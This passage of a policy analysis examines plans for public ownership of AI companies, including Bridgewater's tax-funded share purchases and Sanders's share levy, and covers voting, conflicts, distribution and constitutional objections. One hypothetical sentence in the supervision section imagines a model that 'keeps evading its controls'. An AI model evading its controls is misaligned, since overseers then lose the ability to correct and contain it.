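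The trust that held the government's stake in AIG, an insurer, had a narrower purpose. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, in return for shares that would carry nearly 80% of the votes. The bank also supervised other financial companies and helped carry out monetary policy, and it didn't want the stake to conflict with those jobs. So in January 2009 it put the stake in a trust for the benefit of the Treasury, and three trustees decided how to vote the shares.

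The trustees helped recruit new directors, and AIG replaced much of its board that year. But the trustees' independence had limits. The trust agreement stated the New York Fed's view that repaying the government and avoiding disruption to financial markets would both serve the value of the shares. Critics in Congress also pointed to the trustees' past ties to the Federal Reserve, where one of them had worked for decades. In March 2009, when AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to the unit that had nearly destroyed it, the public blamed the government rather than the trustees.

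The AIG trust gave its shares to the Treasury in January 2011, and the Treasury sold the last of its AIG stake in December 2012. Bridgewater's temporary holder would have a similar job, except that it would receive new shares every year while the tax lasted. Congress could reasonably tell a short-term holder to vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If the holding became permanent, somebody would need the power to vote against bad directors.

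### Passing the votes to citizens

Letting citizens vote fits Jensen's argument best, because each person would own part of AI without an official in between. But few would vote. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found that small American investors cast only about a third of their votes. Most of those investors had chosen to buy shares. People who got theirs automatically would probably vote less, especially if they owned small stakes in twenty companies with separate elections.

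The fund manager Vanguard asks investors in some of its funds to choose a general voting policy, such as following each board's recommendations, and then votes on their behalf. A citizens' scheme could do the same. Most people would never change the default policy, so it would matter more than the choice. If 10% of citizens chose a policy and the rest kept the default, whoever wrote the default would in effect control 90% of the public's votes.

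The law forbids officials and members to vote the shares held by the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal staff, so the private firms that manage the money vote them. The same arrangement for AI stakes would keep votes from the government but give them to a few very large investment firms, which is an odd result for a plan meant to spread economic power.

### Seats on the board

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public votes and a board seat at each covered company. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders says this would let Americans stop harmful developments in AI, and that board members could oppose decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. The LPE Project likewise expects the seats to let the public block decisions that harm it. But a single director among ten could only ask questions, read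 confidential plans and warn the others, and would need allies to block a decision.

Directors also owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever appointed them. Suppose a model would replace 50,000 call-centre workers and earn its developer $2 billion a year. A public director at an ordinary company couldn't properly vote against releasing it just to save the jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the people the business affects, so a director there would have more freedom to oppose the release. But if the model were blocked, the public would still lose profits it had bought shares to receive.

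Holding board seats at several rivals could also violate American competition law, which generally forbids the same person to sit on the boards of two competing companies. The Justice Department has applied this rule to a single investor that sends different people to each board. Congress could make an exception for a public fund, but the fund would still learn the secret plans of competing laboratories. It would also need to keep its directors separate from the staff who buy shares. Otherwise, it could buy shares from ordinary investors who didn't know that good news was about to come out.

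### When the regulator is also an owner

Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, and writers in the Washington Examiner object to government ownership partly because an owner never wants its companies to fail. A regulator sometimes has to let a company fail. If a developer couldn't make its main product safe, the regulator might be right to keep the product off the market, even if the company went bankrupt.

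There is some evidence that governments go easier on organisations they own. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private organisations covered by the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face a penalty when they did. Most of these public organisations were utilities that a government owned outright. A minority stake in an AI company would probably have a weaker effect, though the sums would be far larger.

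Companies may also see a public stake as useful in negotiations. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had been privately suggesting government ownership to the Trump administration since early 2025, and raised it again in June 2026 during wider talks on AI regulation. A stake would give the government a reason to avoid rules that would lower its value, even if Altman sincerely wants the public to share in AI's gains.

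Supporters of public ownership reply that an owner gets information and influence that an outsider doesn't. How much an owner gets depends on the terms of the stake. The Intel stake came with no special access to information, and a holder of non-voting shares has little formal influence. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents and question staff would learn far more than most shareholders, and wouldn't need to own shares.

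Influence is the better argument, especially for an owner with stakes in every major developer. Suppose two laboratories each cut short their safety tests to release a model before the other. An investor in only one of them gains if it wins the race. An investor with equal stakes in both gains little whichever wins, and loses if haste causes a disaster that hurts the whole industry, so it would have good reason to vote for directors who favor slowing down. Unfortunately, it would also gain if the two stopped competing on price. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping ownership of American airlines had raised fares by 3% to 7%, although other economists dispute the finding.

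Giving the shares to citizens would remove the state as a shareholder, which is probably the best answer to Schrager's objection. The state would still have a financial interest, though, because it would collect the token tax. If the tax raised $320 billion a year and a strict safety rule cut AI spending by 10%, the government would lose $32 billion a year. If the same rule cut the value of $600 billion of shares by 10%, their owners would have a one-time loss of $60 billion. The lost tax would exceed that within two years.

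American states were in this position after 1998, when the big tobacco companies agreed to make yearly payments to settle the states' lawsuits. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, and the company said it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, which had sued the industry only a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond.

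### Would voters who own AI shares still want strict rules?

If citizens hold the shares, the conflict moves from the government to the voters, though it would be small at first. A rule that cut the value of AI shares by 20% would cost someone with $1,875 of them $375. If the rule also lowered a worker's risk of losing a year's pay of $60,000 by one percentage point, that would be worth $600 to the worker. A retired person has no job to protect and might only lose the $375. If holdings grew to $20,000 each, the loss would be $4,000, and many more people would have a financial reason to object.

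Small holdings can affect how people vote in elections. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters a small amount of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters were more likely than a comparison group to vote for parties that supported the peace process. The amounts were too small for self-interest to explain the change, and Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

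Owners of AI shares might likewise pay more attention to AI, which could lead them to oppose regulation if they noticed that a new rule had reduced profits, or to support it if an accident at one laboratory had lowered share prices across the industry. The Israeli participants also had to make trading decisions every week, whereas many Americans would forget they had an account. About six in ten American adults already own shares, often including AI companies through retirement funds, so the plan would mainly affect people who own none.

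The warrants that Citizens Union has proposed would carry no vote until someone used them to buy shares. They could also give their owners more reason than ordinary shareholders have to favour taking risks. The warrants would pay off only if the company was extraordinarily successful, so their owners would lose less than shareholders if a gamble failed.

### Supervising companies the public owns

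Bridgewater's plan would add to these conflicts, because the firm wants the government to watch the same companies more closely. Hedgeweek reports that Jensen fears a few companies could control much of the world's AI computing capacity within the next few years. He compares extra supervision above his 5% threshold to the treatment of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

The largest American banks must write plans for closing down without a rescue and pass regular stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined recession. Federal Reserve examiners work with them year-round. The equivalent for AI might include tests of dangerous abilities, reports on what a company's computers are doing, and a plan for withdrawing a model quickly. Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net says which of these Bridgewater wants.

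Supervisors often have to act before outsiders can see the danger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its staff hadn't acted forcefully enough. Strong action a year earlier would have hurt the bank's shareholders while the bank still looked healthy. If every voter had owned shares in the bank, supervisors would have found it even harder to act.

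The government's interviews with laboratory staff would involve similar conflicts of interest. Staff often know of problems first, but many own a lot of their employer's stock and would lose money if a warning delayed a product. An official whose government also owned the stock would have a reason to accept a reassuring answer. Having a separate agency conduct the interviews, and legally protecting staff who report problems, would reduce both conflicts.

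What the staff say could also affect share prices. Suppose an engineer tells officials that a model keeps evading its controls and won't be ready for another six months. If investors knew, the company's shares would fall from $100 to $85. A government buyer who knew this would be trading on secret information if it stopped buying, and knowingly overpaying with public money if it continued. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping the interviews secret from the buyer and making it buy on a fixed schedule, although other traders could then predict its purchases.

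Federal law tries to keep officials from deciding matters that affect their own wealth, and universal share ownership would strain those rules. Officials can generally handle a case about a particular company if they own no more than $15,000 of its listed shares, but that exemption doesn't cover shares in private developers. The rule for judges is stricter, and owning even one share in a company disqualifies them from its cases. If every citizen owned shares in OpenAI directly, every federal judge would have a conflict in any case involving OpenAI. Courts let judges sit when nobody else could hear a case, but Congress could avoid the conflict by giving people units in a common fund. The law doesn't treat a judge who owns part of such a fund as an owner of the companies in it unless the judge helps manage it.

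## Which members of the public would gain, and by how much?

Splitting $600 billion of shares equally among about 320 million American citizens would give each person $1,875. Including all residents, about 340 million people, would lower that to about $1,760. If customers respond to the tax by using less AI, the amount per citizen could be nearer $1,400. If only a third of the money goes to shares, it would fall from $1,875 to $625.

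If annual dividends were 1% of the share price, a holding of $1,875 would pay about $19 a year, so almost all of the benefit depends on the share price. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the government spends $600 billion at the start of every year for ten years while prices move steadily to their final level.

| AI share prices | Value of one $1,875 grant | Yearly dividend at 1% | Value of ten yearly grants |
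|---|---|---|---|
| Rise fivefold | $9,375 | $94 | About $50,000 |
| Stay flat | $1,875 | $19 | $18,750 |
| Halve | $938 | $9 | About $13,000 |

Only the ten-year column contains sums that would change most people's lives, and reaching them would require $1.7 trillion of taxed AI spending every year. A fivefold rise would also be hard to achieve, because it would take the $14 trillion group of AI companies to $70 trillion. *We're all AI investors now, and that's risky* (Schrager, 2026) puts the whole American stock market at about $75 trillion today.

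### Equal shares beside present ownership

The poorer half of American households owned 1.1% of household-held shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data republished in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026). The richest tenth as a whole has nearly nine-tenths of the total.

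On these figures, the poorer half owns roughly $600 billion of shares, about as much as Bridgewater's tax might raise. Equal grants would give that half another $300 billion, increasing its holdings by about 50%, but its portion of all household-held shares would rise only from 1.1% to about 1.6%. The figures somewhat overstate how concentrated ownership is because they leave out most workplace retirement plans, where many middle-income families keep their shares.

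In 2022, the year of the Federal Reserve's last published family survey, 58% of families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market*. The other 42%, roughly 55 million families, owned none and would gain the most relative to what they have. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports a median holding of $12,600 among families in the bottom half. That figure must cover only families that own shares, because most in the bottom half don't. A family of four would get $7,500 under the plan, about 60% of that median holding.

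The grants would also narrow racial gaps in share ownership a little. Pew Research Center reports from the same survey that 66% of White families owned shares, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families. Among owners, the median White family had $67,800 in shares and the median Black family had $16,500. An extra $7,500 would increase the White family's holding by 11% and the Black family's by 45%, though the gap in dollars would stay the same.

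### What AI users would pay

If AI companies pass the whole tax on to customers, and Americans end up paying all of it, the average citizen would pay $1,875 in higher prices and get $1,875 of shares. For that person, the plan would amount to compulsory saving in AI companies. Owners of AI companies would lose some profit too, but most of the redistribution would be from people who use a lot of AI, directly or through the things they buy, to people who use little.

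If the tax raised $320 billion in a year, that would be enough to give each citizen $1,000 of shares. If businesses paid two-thirds of the tax and passed the cost on to their customers, prices in general would be about 1% higher than without it, since American consumers spend about $21 trillion a year. The table compares two imaginary couples, one with a single $20-a-month AI subscription and the other with two subscriptions at $200 a month each.

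| Per year | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions before tax | $240 | $4,800 |
| Tax on subscriptions | $84 | $1,680 |
| Other spending | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| Higher prices on other spending | $400 | $1,500 |
| Total cost | $484 | $3,180 |
| Shares received | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net result | Gain of $1,516 | Loss of $1,180 |

Most of the light users' cost comes from ordinary shopping, so a household that never used a chatbot would still pay about $400. The couple would pay in cash but receive shares. If the law stopped them from selling for ten years, they would have $484 less cash each year in the meantime, apart from about $20 in dividends on each year's grant. A household with savings could easily cover that, but one behind on its rent might have to borrow.

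Heavy users aren't always rich, either. A freelance translator who spends $6,000 a year on AI and earns $45,000 would owe $2,100 in tax on that spending, and might not be able to raise prices if competitors used less AI or worked abroad. Exempting business users would protect the translator but remove most of the revenue.

### How much would reach people who lose their jobs?

In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, Jensen calls job displacement by AI one of the most plausible risks to the economy. Equal shares are a poorly targeted way to help displaced workers. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios for the next 30 years. In the third, AI displaces workers in one occupation after another, perhaps starting with call centre workers and later reaching some kinds of lawyer. New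 jobs appear, but many people can't fill them, and about 3 million are out of work because of AI at any one time.

If 3 million displaced workers each got $1,875 of shares, they would receive $5.6 billion of the $600 billion, or less than 1%. The rest would go to children, retired people and workers who still had their jobs. In the harshest scenario, the number of workers falls by 6%, or about 10 million, and displaced workers would still get about 3% of the money. For a worker who had lost a $60,000 salary, the shares would equal about 11 days' pay.

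Equal shares do serve Bridgewater's second purpose, which is to share AI's gains widely. Everybody qualifies without having to prove that AI took their job, which can be difficult. When a company cuts 500 jobs after a merger, a recession and the purchase of an AI system, no official can tell which workers AI displaced.

### Shares as insurance against AI

Equal shares would be better targeted than this arithmetic suggests if their price rose when people lost work to AI. Economists have a theory of why it might. Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas argued in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (2012) that innovation moves income away from existing workers and firms, and that shares in fast-growing companies partly protect their owners against this loss. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, applied a similar idea to AI in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), arguing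 that AI shares may be expensive partly because investors want protection in case very rapid AI progress leaves them worse off.

If he is right, investors who value the insurance bid up the shares, so anyone who buys them, including the government, should expect a lower return on average. That could still be a good bargain for a worker with no savings, but it makes less sense for a retired person on a pension, who has no job to insure.

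The theory is hard to test because AI hasn't yet caused a large fall in wages. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, says the measured effects have been limited so far. It also warns that the gains may go to consumers or to other companies rather than to the AI laboratories.

Another weakness is that share prices move when investors' expectations change, which may be years before the layoffs. Suppose investors realise in 2029 that AI will soon do most call-centre work, and AI shares triple. If the government buys half of a call-centre worker's shares before the rise and half after it, only the first half gains from it. When the worker loses the job in 2032, the shares bought later pay nothing extra, because their price already reflected the expected layoffs. The plan's purchases would probably be largest in its last years, so many of the shares might be bought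 too late to insure workers against losing their jobs.

The grant would also provide very little cover. If AI shares tripled, a worker would need to have held $30,000 of them, 16 times the proposed grant, to gain one year's pay of $60,000. Ten annual grants would come closer, but only if the price rise came near the end of the decade.

In a crash, the stakes would add to people's losses instead of insuring against them. Ray Dalio, who founded Bridgewater and has since left, expects AI to raise productivity greatly but also calls it "a bubble that is going to have devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). Americans are already heavily exposed to shares, which made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, 2026, *Stocks drive record share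 of American wealth*).

Schrager warns that a fall in the stock market would hit more than 60% of households at once, and that people who felt poorer would spend less, which could deepen a recession. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that each dollar of lost share wealth cuts yearly spending by about 3 cents. By that estimate, if American households lost $20 trillion, they would spend about $600 billion less a year, or about 2% of the economy's output.

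Bridgewater's plan would add little to that. If the public's $600 billion of shares halved in value, the same estimate implies that spending would fall by a further $9 billion. Even if poorer owners reacted several times as strongly, the effect on the economy would be slight. The harm would fall on people laid off in the crash, because their grants would be worth only $938 each, while unemployment benefits don't shrink when the stock market falls.

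### The same money spent on lower payroll taxes

Suppose the tax raises $600 billion over four years, an average of $150 billion a year. Payroll taxes take 15.3% of most wages, split between workers and employers, and raise about $1.7 trillion a year. With that extra $150 billion a year, the government could lower the combined rate by about 1.35 percentage points. If workers got the full benefit, someone earning $60,000 would gain $810 a year, or $3,240 over the four years.

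A single person earning more than about $35,000 a year would gain more from this tax cut than from $1,875 of shares. For a family of four with one earner, the threshold is about $139,000, because the children and the other parent would also get shares. People who had already lost their jobs to AI would gain nothing from the tax cut.

Dynan and colleagues note that the government could limit the cut to earnings below a threshold. For the same $150 billion, it could exempt roughly the first $5,800 of each worker's yearly pay, which would be worth about $880 to almost everyone with a job. That would help low earners much more than cutting the rate.

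Another advantage of a payroll tax cut is that it makes people cheaper to employ. According to Dynan and colleagues, abolishing the tax would lower the cost of employing someone by about 15%. But a cut of $150 billion a year would lower it by little more than 1%, and few employers would choose a person over an AI system for that saving. Dynan and colleagues also warn that large cuts would weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security and Medicare benefits, which helps protect both programmes politically.

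### The same money spent on displaced workers

American unemployment insurance generally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Paying half of a $60,000 salary to 3 million people for a full year would cost $90 billion. The plan's $150 billion a year would cover that and leave $60 billion for training or higher benefits. In the scenario with 10 million people out of work, the payments would cost about $300 billion a year, so the money would run out after about six months.

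Longer unemployment benefits can keep people out of work longer. A study by Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis, which Dynan and colleagues cite, found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. Wage insurance avoids part of this problem by paying people only once they have a new job. An American programme offered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year. Evaluations found that the programme got more people back to work without clearly lowering their later earnings. It closed to newly displaced workers in 2022.

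Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution has worked out the costs of a related idea, insurance to protect workers from disruption by AI, which he proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Unlike equal shares, such insurance can concentrate the money on people who need it.

In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% wanted a guaranteed public job programme if machines did almost all paid work, while 31% preferred a basic income. At $50,000 a job, $150 billion a year would employ 3 million people. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people, since many families can't afford such care and some of the work needs little training. A basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, so the plan's whole $600 billion would fund it for about six weeks.

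### When would shares be the better use?

Unemployment benefits and retraining help most when displaced workers eventually find other jobs, but they do much less about a lasting shift of income from wages to profits. In the harshest of the four scenarios, AI makes the economy about 9% bigger after ten years, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof of such a shift could be a mistake, because capital owners might by then have enough political power to block public ownership.

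This is a good reason to start buying some shares early, but $600 billion wouldn't buy much of the gain. Nine percent of today's economy is about $2.8 trillion a year. The public's claim on profits from $600 billion of shares would be about $30 billion a year, or roughly 1% of that. Even if profits grew fivefold, the public would receive only about 5% of the $2.8 trillion.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small and writing laws that expand the programmes automatically. Congress could, for example, require share purchases to begin once profits reach a set fraction of national income, and support for displaced workers to begin once unemployment stays above a set level. Anthropic has also proposed help in stages. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's plan as capital accounts and wage insurance now, larger unemployment benefits if joblessness reaches recession levels, and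 payments like a basic income only if joblessness rises far above those levels.

Under a simple rule, revenue from Bridgewater's tax would go to buying shares while unemployment was low and to displaced workers when it rose. People would get cash when they needed it most. But the scheme would stop buying shares in recessions, when they were cheap, and the tax might raise much less after a crash.

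### Residents who aren't citizens

If "citizens" is meant literally, more than 20 million people who live in the United States would get no shares but would still pay the tax. In the earlier example, the couple who use AI lightly would lose $484 a year if neither was a citizen. A non-citizen engineer who helped build the models would get shares only through an employer or by buying them. Including all residents would lower each citizen's grant by only about 6%.

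Congress could set eligibility somewhere between the two. Alaska pays its dividend to permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens, and the federal pandemic payments of 2020 went to many non-citizens who had Social Security numbers. Citizens who live abroad pose the opposite problem, because they would receive shares without paying much of an American tax on AI usage.

### People not yet born

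The gap between generations would widen over time. If a citizen left $1,875 invested and earned 4% a year after inflation, the holding would be worth about $6,100 after 30 years, while a child born then might start with nothing. Dynan and colleagues describe accounts that would treat generations more equally. Everyone would get the same number of claims on a public fund at birth or adulthood and turn them into a pension in old age, but could never sell them or borrow against them. Dynan and colleagues admit that people might not feel they owned such claims. A sense of ownership is a large part of the case for giving out shares instead of cash.

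### People in other countries

Senator Sanders defends his own plan for public ownership by saying AI is built on "our collective intelligence", including books, songs, journalism and computer code from many generations (Fortune, 2026). If that gives the public a claim to AI's profits, it's hard to see why only Americans should have one. Developers trained their models on writing from all over the world and relied on foreign workers, including Kenyans whom an OpenAI contractor paid less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text (Time, 2023).

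Windfall Trust objects that public stakes would help only people with a US passport, about 4% of the world's population. Some of the people left out could be among those AI harms most. Call centres and other outsourcing firms employ more than 1.5 million people in the Philippines, many of them serving American customers. If AI replaced these workers, a retired American would own part of the company responsible, but the workers would not.

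Bridgewater could reasonably reply that a government spending its taxpayers' money should put them first. Sharing $600 billion with the whole world would give each person only about $73. Other governments could copy the plan by taxing AI use at home and buying shares with the proceeds, but poor countries would raise very little. If the Philippines spent 1% of its national income on AI, a 35% tax would raise about $1.7 billion, or roughly $15 per person.

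## How does the plan differ from other proposals for a public stake in AI?

Bridgewater would pay for the public's shares. Most rival plans would have companies give up shares for free, either voluntarily or because a law required it. The rival plans also differ from one another on who should hold the shares and whether people should get shares, cash or public services.

### Early plans for a share levy

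A share levy is a tax that a company pays with its own shares instead of cash. Sam Altman proposed one in a 2021 essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". Companies above a certain value would give an "American Equity Fund" shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year (Diamant, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). The fund would give every adult shares, plus cash from a 2.5% tax on privately owned land. Altman estimated that after a decade of fast growth each adult might get about $13,500 a year.

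The levy would apply to large companies in every industry. If a company paid it in new shares, its original owners would have given up about 22% of the company after ten years and half after 28 years.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the public take a stake only once, and only in AI companies. They leave the rate to politicians but don't want the public to get a controlling stake. Small firms could be exempt. A chipmaker would count as an AI company if it earned more than a set percentage of its revenue from AI companies.

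They consider several kinds of shares. A company could issue more of the kinds it already has, or it could move its AI business into a separate company and hand over part of that. The second option would suit a company like Alphabet, but the parent could then manipulate the value of the public's stake because no outside shareholders would be watching. The law could also create a new type of share with fixed rights, such as a seat on the board.

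Bearer-Friend and Polcz see a case for giving the shares directly to citizens, who would notice the benefit more. But they expect scattered owners to have little influence over the companies. A public fund could vote its shares and borrow against them when it needed cash.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026 as Senate bill 4825. It turns the professors' idea into legislation, at a much higher rate. Each company it covers would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 more, and someone who had owned 10% of it would own 5%.

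The public would get the same proportion of every class of share, including those with extra votes. At a company like Meta, the public would therefore hold half the votes, and a founder with 61% would be left with about 30%. Bridgewater couldn't achieve this by buying ordinary shares on the stock market.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets a threshold of $200 million a year for a company's combined receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Nvidia would clearly qualify. Axios points out that Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would too.

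A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the levy would apply only to the AI part. The two companies couldn't share directors, and the AI company couldn't lend to the other. The separation would be extremely hard for Google, which uses its Gemini models in its search engine. AT&T took nearly two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

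The president would have to choose the fund's seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The commission would elect as many directors as its votes allowed, potentially about half of each board.

Those directors could put workers, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of the company's finances, whatever company law normally requires. A public director could therefore vote against releasing a model because it threatened jobs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create a new system for regulating the industry. The bill bars the fund from rescuing failing companies.

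Sanders's office expects the $7 trillion fund to pay everyone more than $1,000 a year at first, according to its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, or $350 billion. But Congress would have to approve the spending, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

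The fund might also run short of cash. If AI companies paid dividends of 1%, it would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The bill doesn't ban share sales, but payments must not require them. The rest of the money for payments would have to come from voluntary sales, borrowing or higher dividends. With half of the votes, the fund might be able to get higher dividends.

### Voluntary stakes

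President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). White House officials had discussed a plan with Altman in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government to finance an investment fund for the public, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

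This fund could resemble the Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026. OpenAI's fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so it would be less risky than Bridgewater's selection. It could pay its returns to American households.

In July, Moon (2026) reported in Engadget that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the public a 5% stake. If all the companies in Sanders's $14 trillion group agreed, the public would get $700 billion of shares, more than Bridgewater's tax might buy by 2030. If only OpenAI took part, and it was valued at $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $156 per citizen.

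Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing for the LPE Project, call such offers corrupt. They think companies would be giving shares in exchange for weaker regulation, and that the public would probably get nonvoting shares that a later administration could give up. They have no direct evidence of such an exchange, but a company that gives away $50 billion usually expects something in return.

Vice President Vance wants to give people a stake but opposes Sanders's cash dividend. According to Tom's Hardware, he says redistribution leaves poor people subservient to the rich, and he prefers "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table". This is close to Jensen's preference for ownership over government cash. But it's unclear from Vance's remarks who would hold the shares, or whether people would own any individually.

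Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported on 18 June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to fund Trump Accounts. Bessent's version would leave out adults, the people at risk of losing their jobs to AI.

### Taking a stake or buying one

Representative Casar's bill is the closest to the tax half of Bridgewater's plan. It would tax AI usage but spend the money on jobs, so the public would not get a stake in AI companies. The table compares it with the plans for a public stake.

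| Plan | How the public gets shares | Who holds them | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares each year | A public fund, which passes some on | Cash and shares every year, for adults |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | AI companies hand over a minority stake once | A public fund or citizens | Shares, cash or public services |
| Sanders's bill | AI companies issue new shares until the public has half | A Treasury fund run by a commission | Cash and public services, if Congress approves |
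| Trump's voluntary stakes | Companies agree to give shares | Undecided | Undecided |
| Vance's "pre-distribution" | Unclear | Unclear | A stake instead of cash dividends |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Possibly as gifts from companies | A public fund | Possibly a payment from the fund's returns |
| Casar's bill | None | Nobody | Jobs |
| Bridgewater's plan | The government buys them with a 35% tax on AI usage | Apparently each citizen | The shares themselves |

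A share levy would give the public its whole stake at once, while Bridgewater's plan would buy shares only as tax revenue comes in. If a group of AI developers is worth $4 trillion in 2027 and grows by 25% a year, the plan's $600 billion would buy about 9% of the group by 2030. A 15% levy in 2027 would take $600 billion of shares immediately, and the public would get all of their later growth. A 4.3% levy on Sanders's larger group of companies would also take $600 billion of shares.

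A levy also doesn't require a share price. A levy of half of a private company's shares gives the government half of the company, whether the company is worth $400 billion or $500 billion. If the government buys the shares instead, it has to agree on a price with the seller.

The two methods take the money from different people. A levy falls on shareholders, including foreign ones whom the United States struggles to tax in other ways. Under Sanders's bill, someone with $100 of AI shares would be left with about $50. Each resident's part of the $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600, so on paper only people with more than about $41,000 of AI shares would end up worse off. Bridgewater's tax falls largely on people who use AI or buy things from companies that do.

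If AI companies lost value, Sanders's fund would too, and any payments that depended on it would shrink, contrary to his office's claim that the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't. But the public wouldn't have paid for the shares, whereas Bridgewater's scheme could spend $600 billion just before a crash. Because Bridgewater's scheme would buy gradually, Congress could stop it after a year or two if it was working badly, which would be much easier than returning half of every AI company to its former owners.

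### Is a share levy an unconstitutional taking?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), an article on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that Sanders's levy would do this, because shares are property and calling their seizure a tax makes no difference. Otherwise, Congress could take someone's house and call it a tax payable in land rights.

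The article cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a New York law making a landlord accept a cable company's small box on the roof was a taking. It also stresses that owners normally control how their property is used, and that Sanders openly wants the public to have that control over AI companies.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress has a separate power to tax, and that governments don't compensate people for taxes. A tax doesn't have to be in cash, either. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that made oyster packers hand over 10% of their empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The professors add that issuing new shares doesn't confiscate anyone's existing shares, though it makes them worth less. This seems a weak defence of a 50% levy, because owners would lose half the value of their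 stake and half their votes either way.

The professors think the biggest legal obstacle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, like dollar bills. Courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a particular piece of property. No court has decided whether listed shares are fungible enough, though investors often treat them as equivalent to cash.

A tax paid in shares is harder to defend on this ground when the company is private, because private shares have no market price and often come with limits on resale. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock market listings in June, according to The Financial Express. A listing would strengthen the case for taxing them in shares.

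The oyster case also differs from Sanders's bill because the empty shells gave Maryland no say in how the packers ran their businesses. A 5% levy in non-voting shares would look much more like a tax than one that gave the government half the votes and perhaps half the board seats.

Opponents could also argue that the levy is a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. A state with 10% of the country's people would have to supply 10% of the revenue, which is impossible if most AI companies are in California. The rule doesn't apply to excise taxes, which are taxes on an activity, and Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax. The professors concede that the levy would probably look like a tax on property in economic terms, but they consider the scope of the rule uncertain.

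If a court ruled that the levy was a taking, the government would owe fair compensation. For $7 trillion of shares, that would be roughly a year of federal spending.

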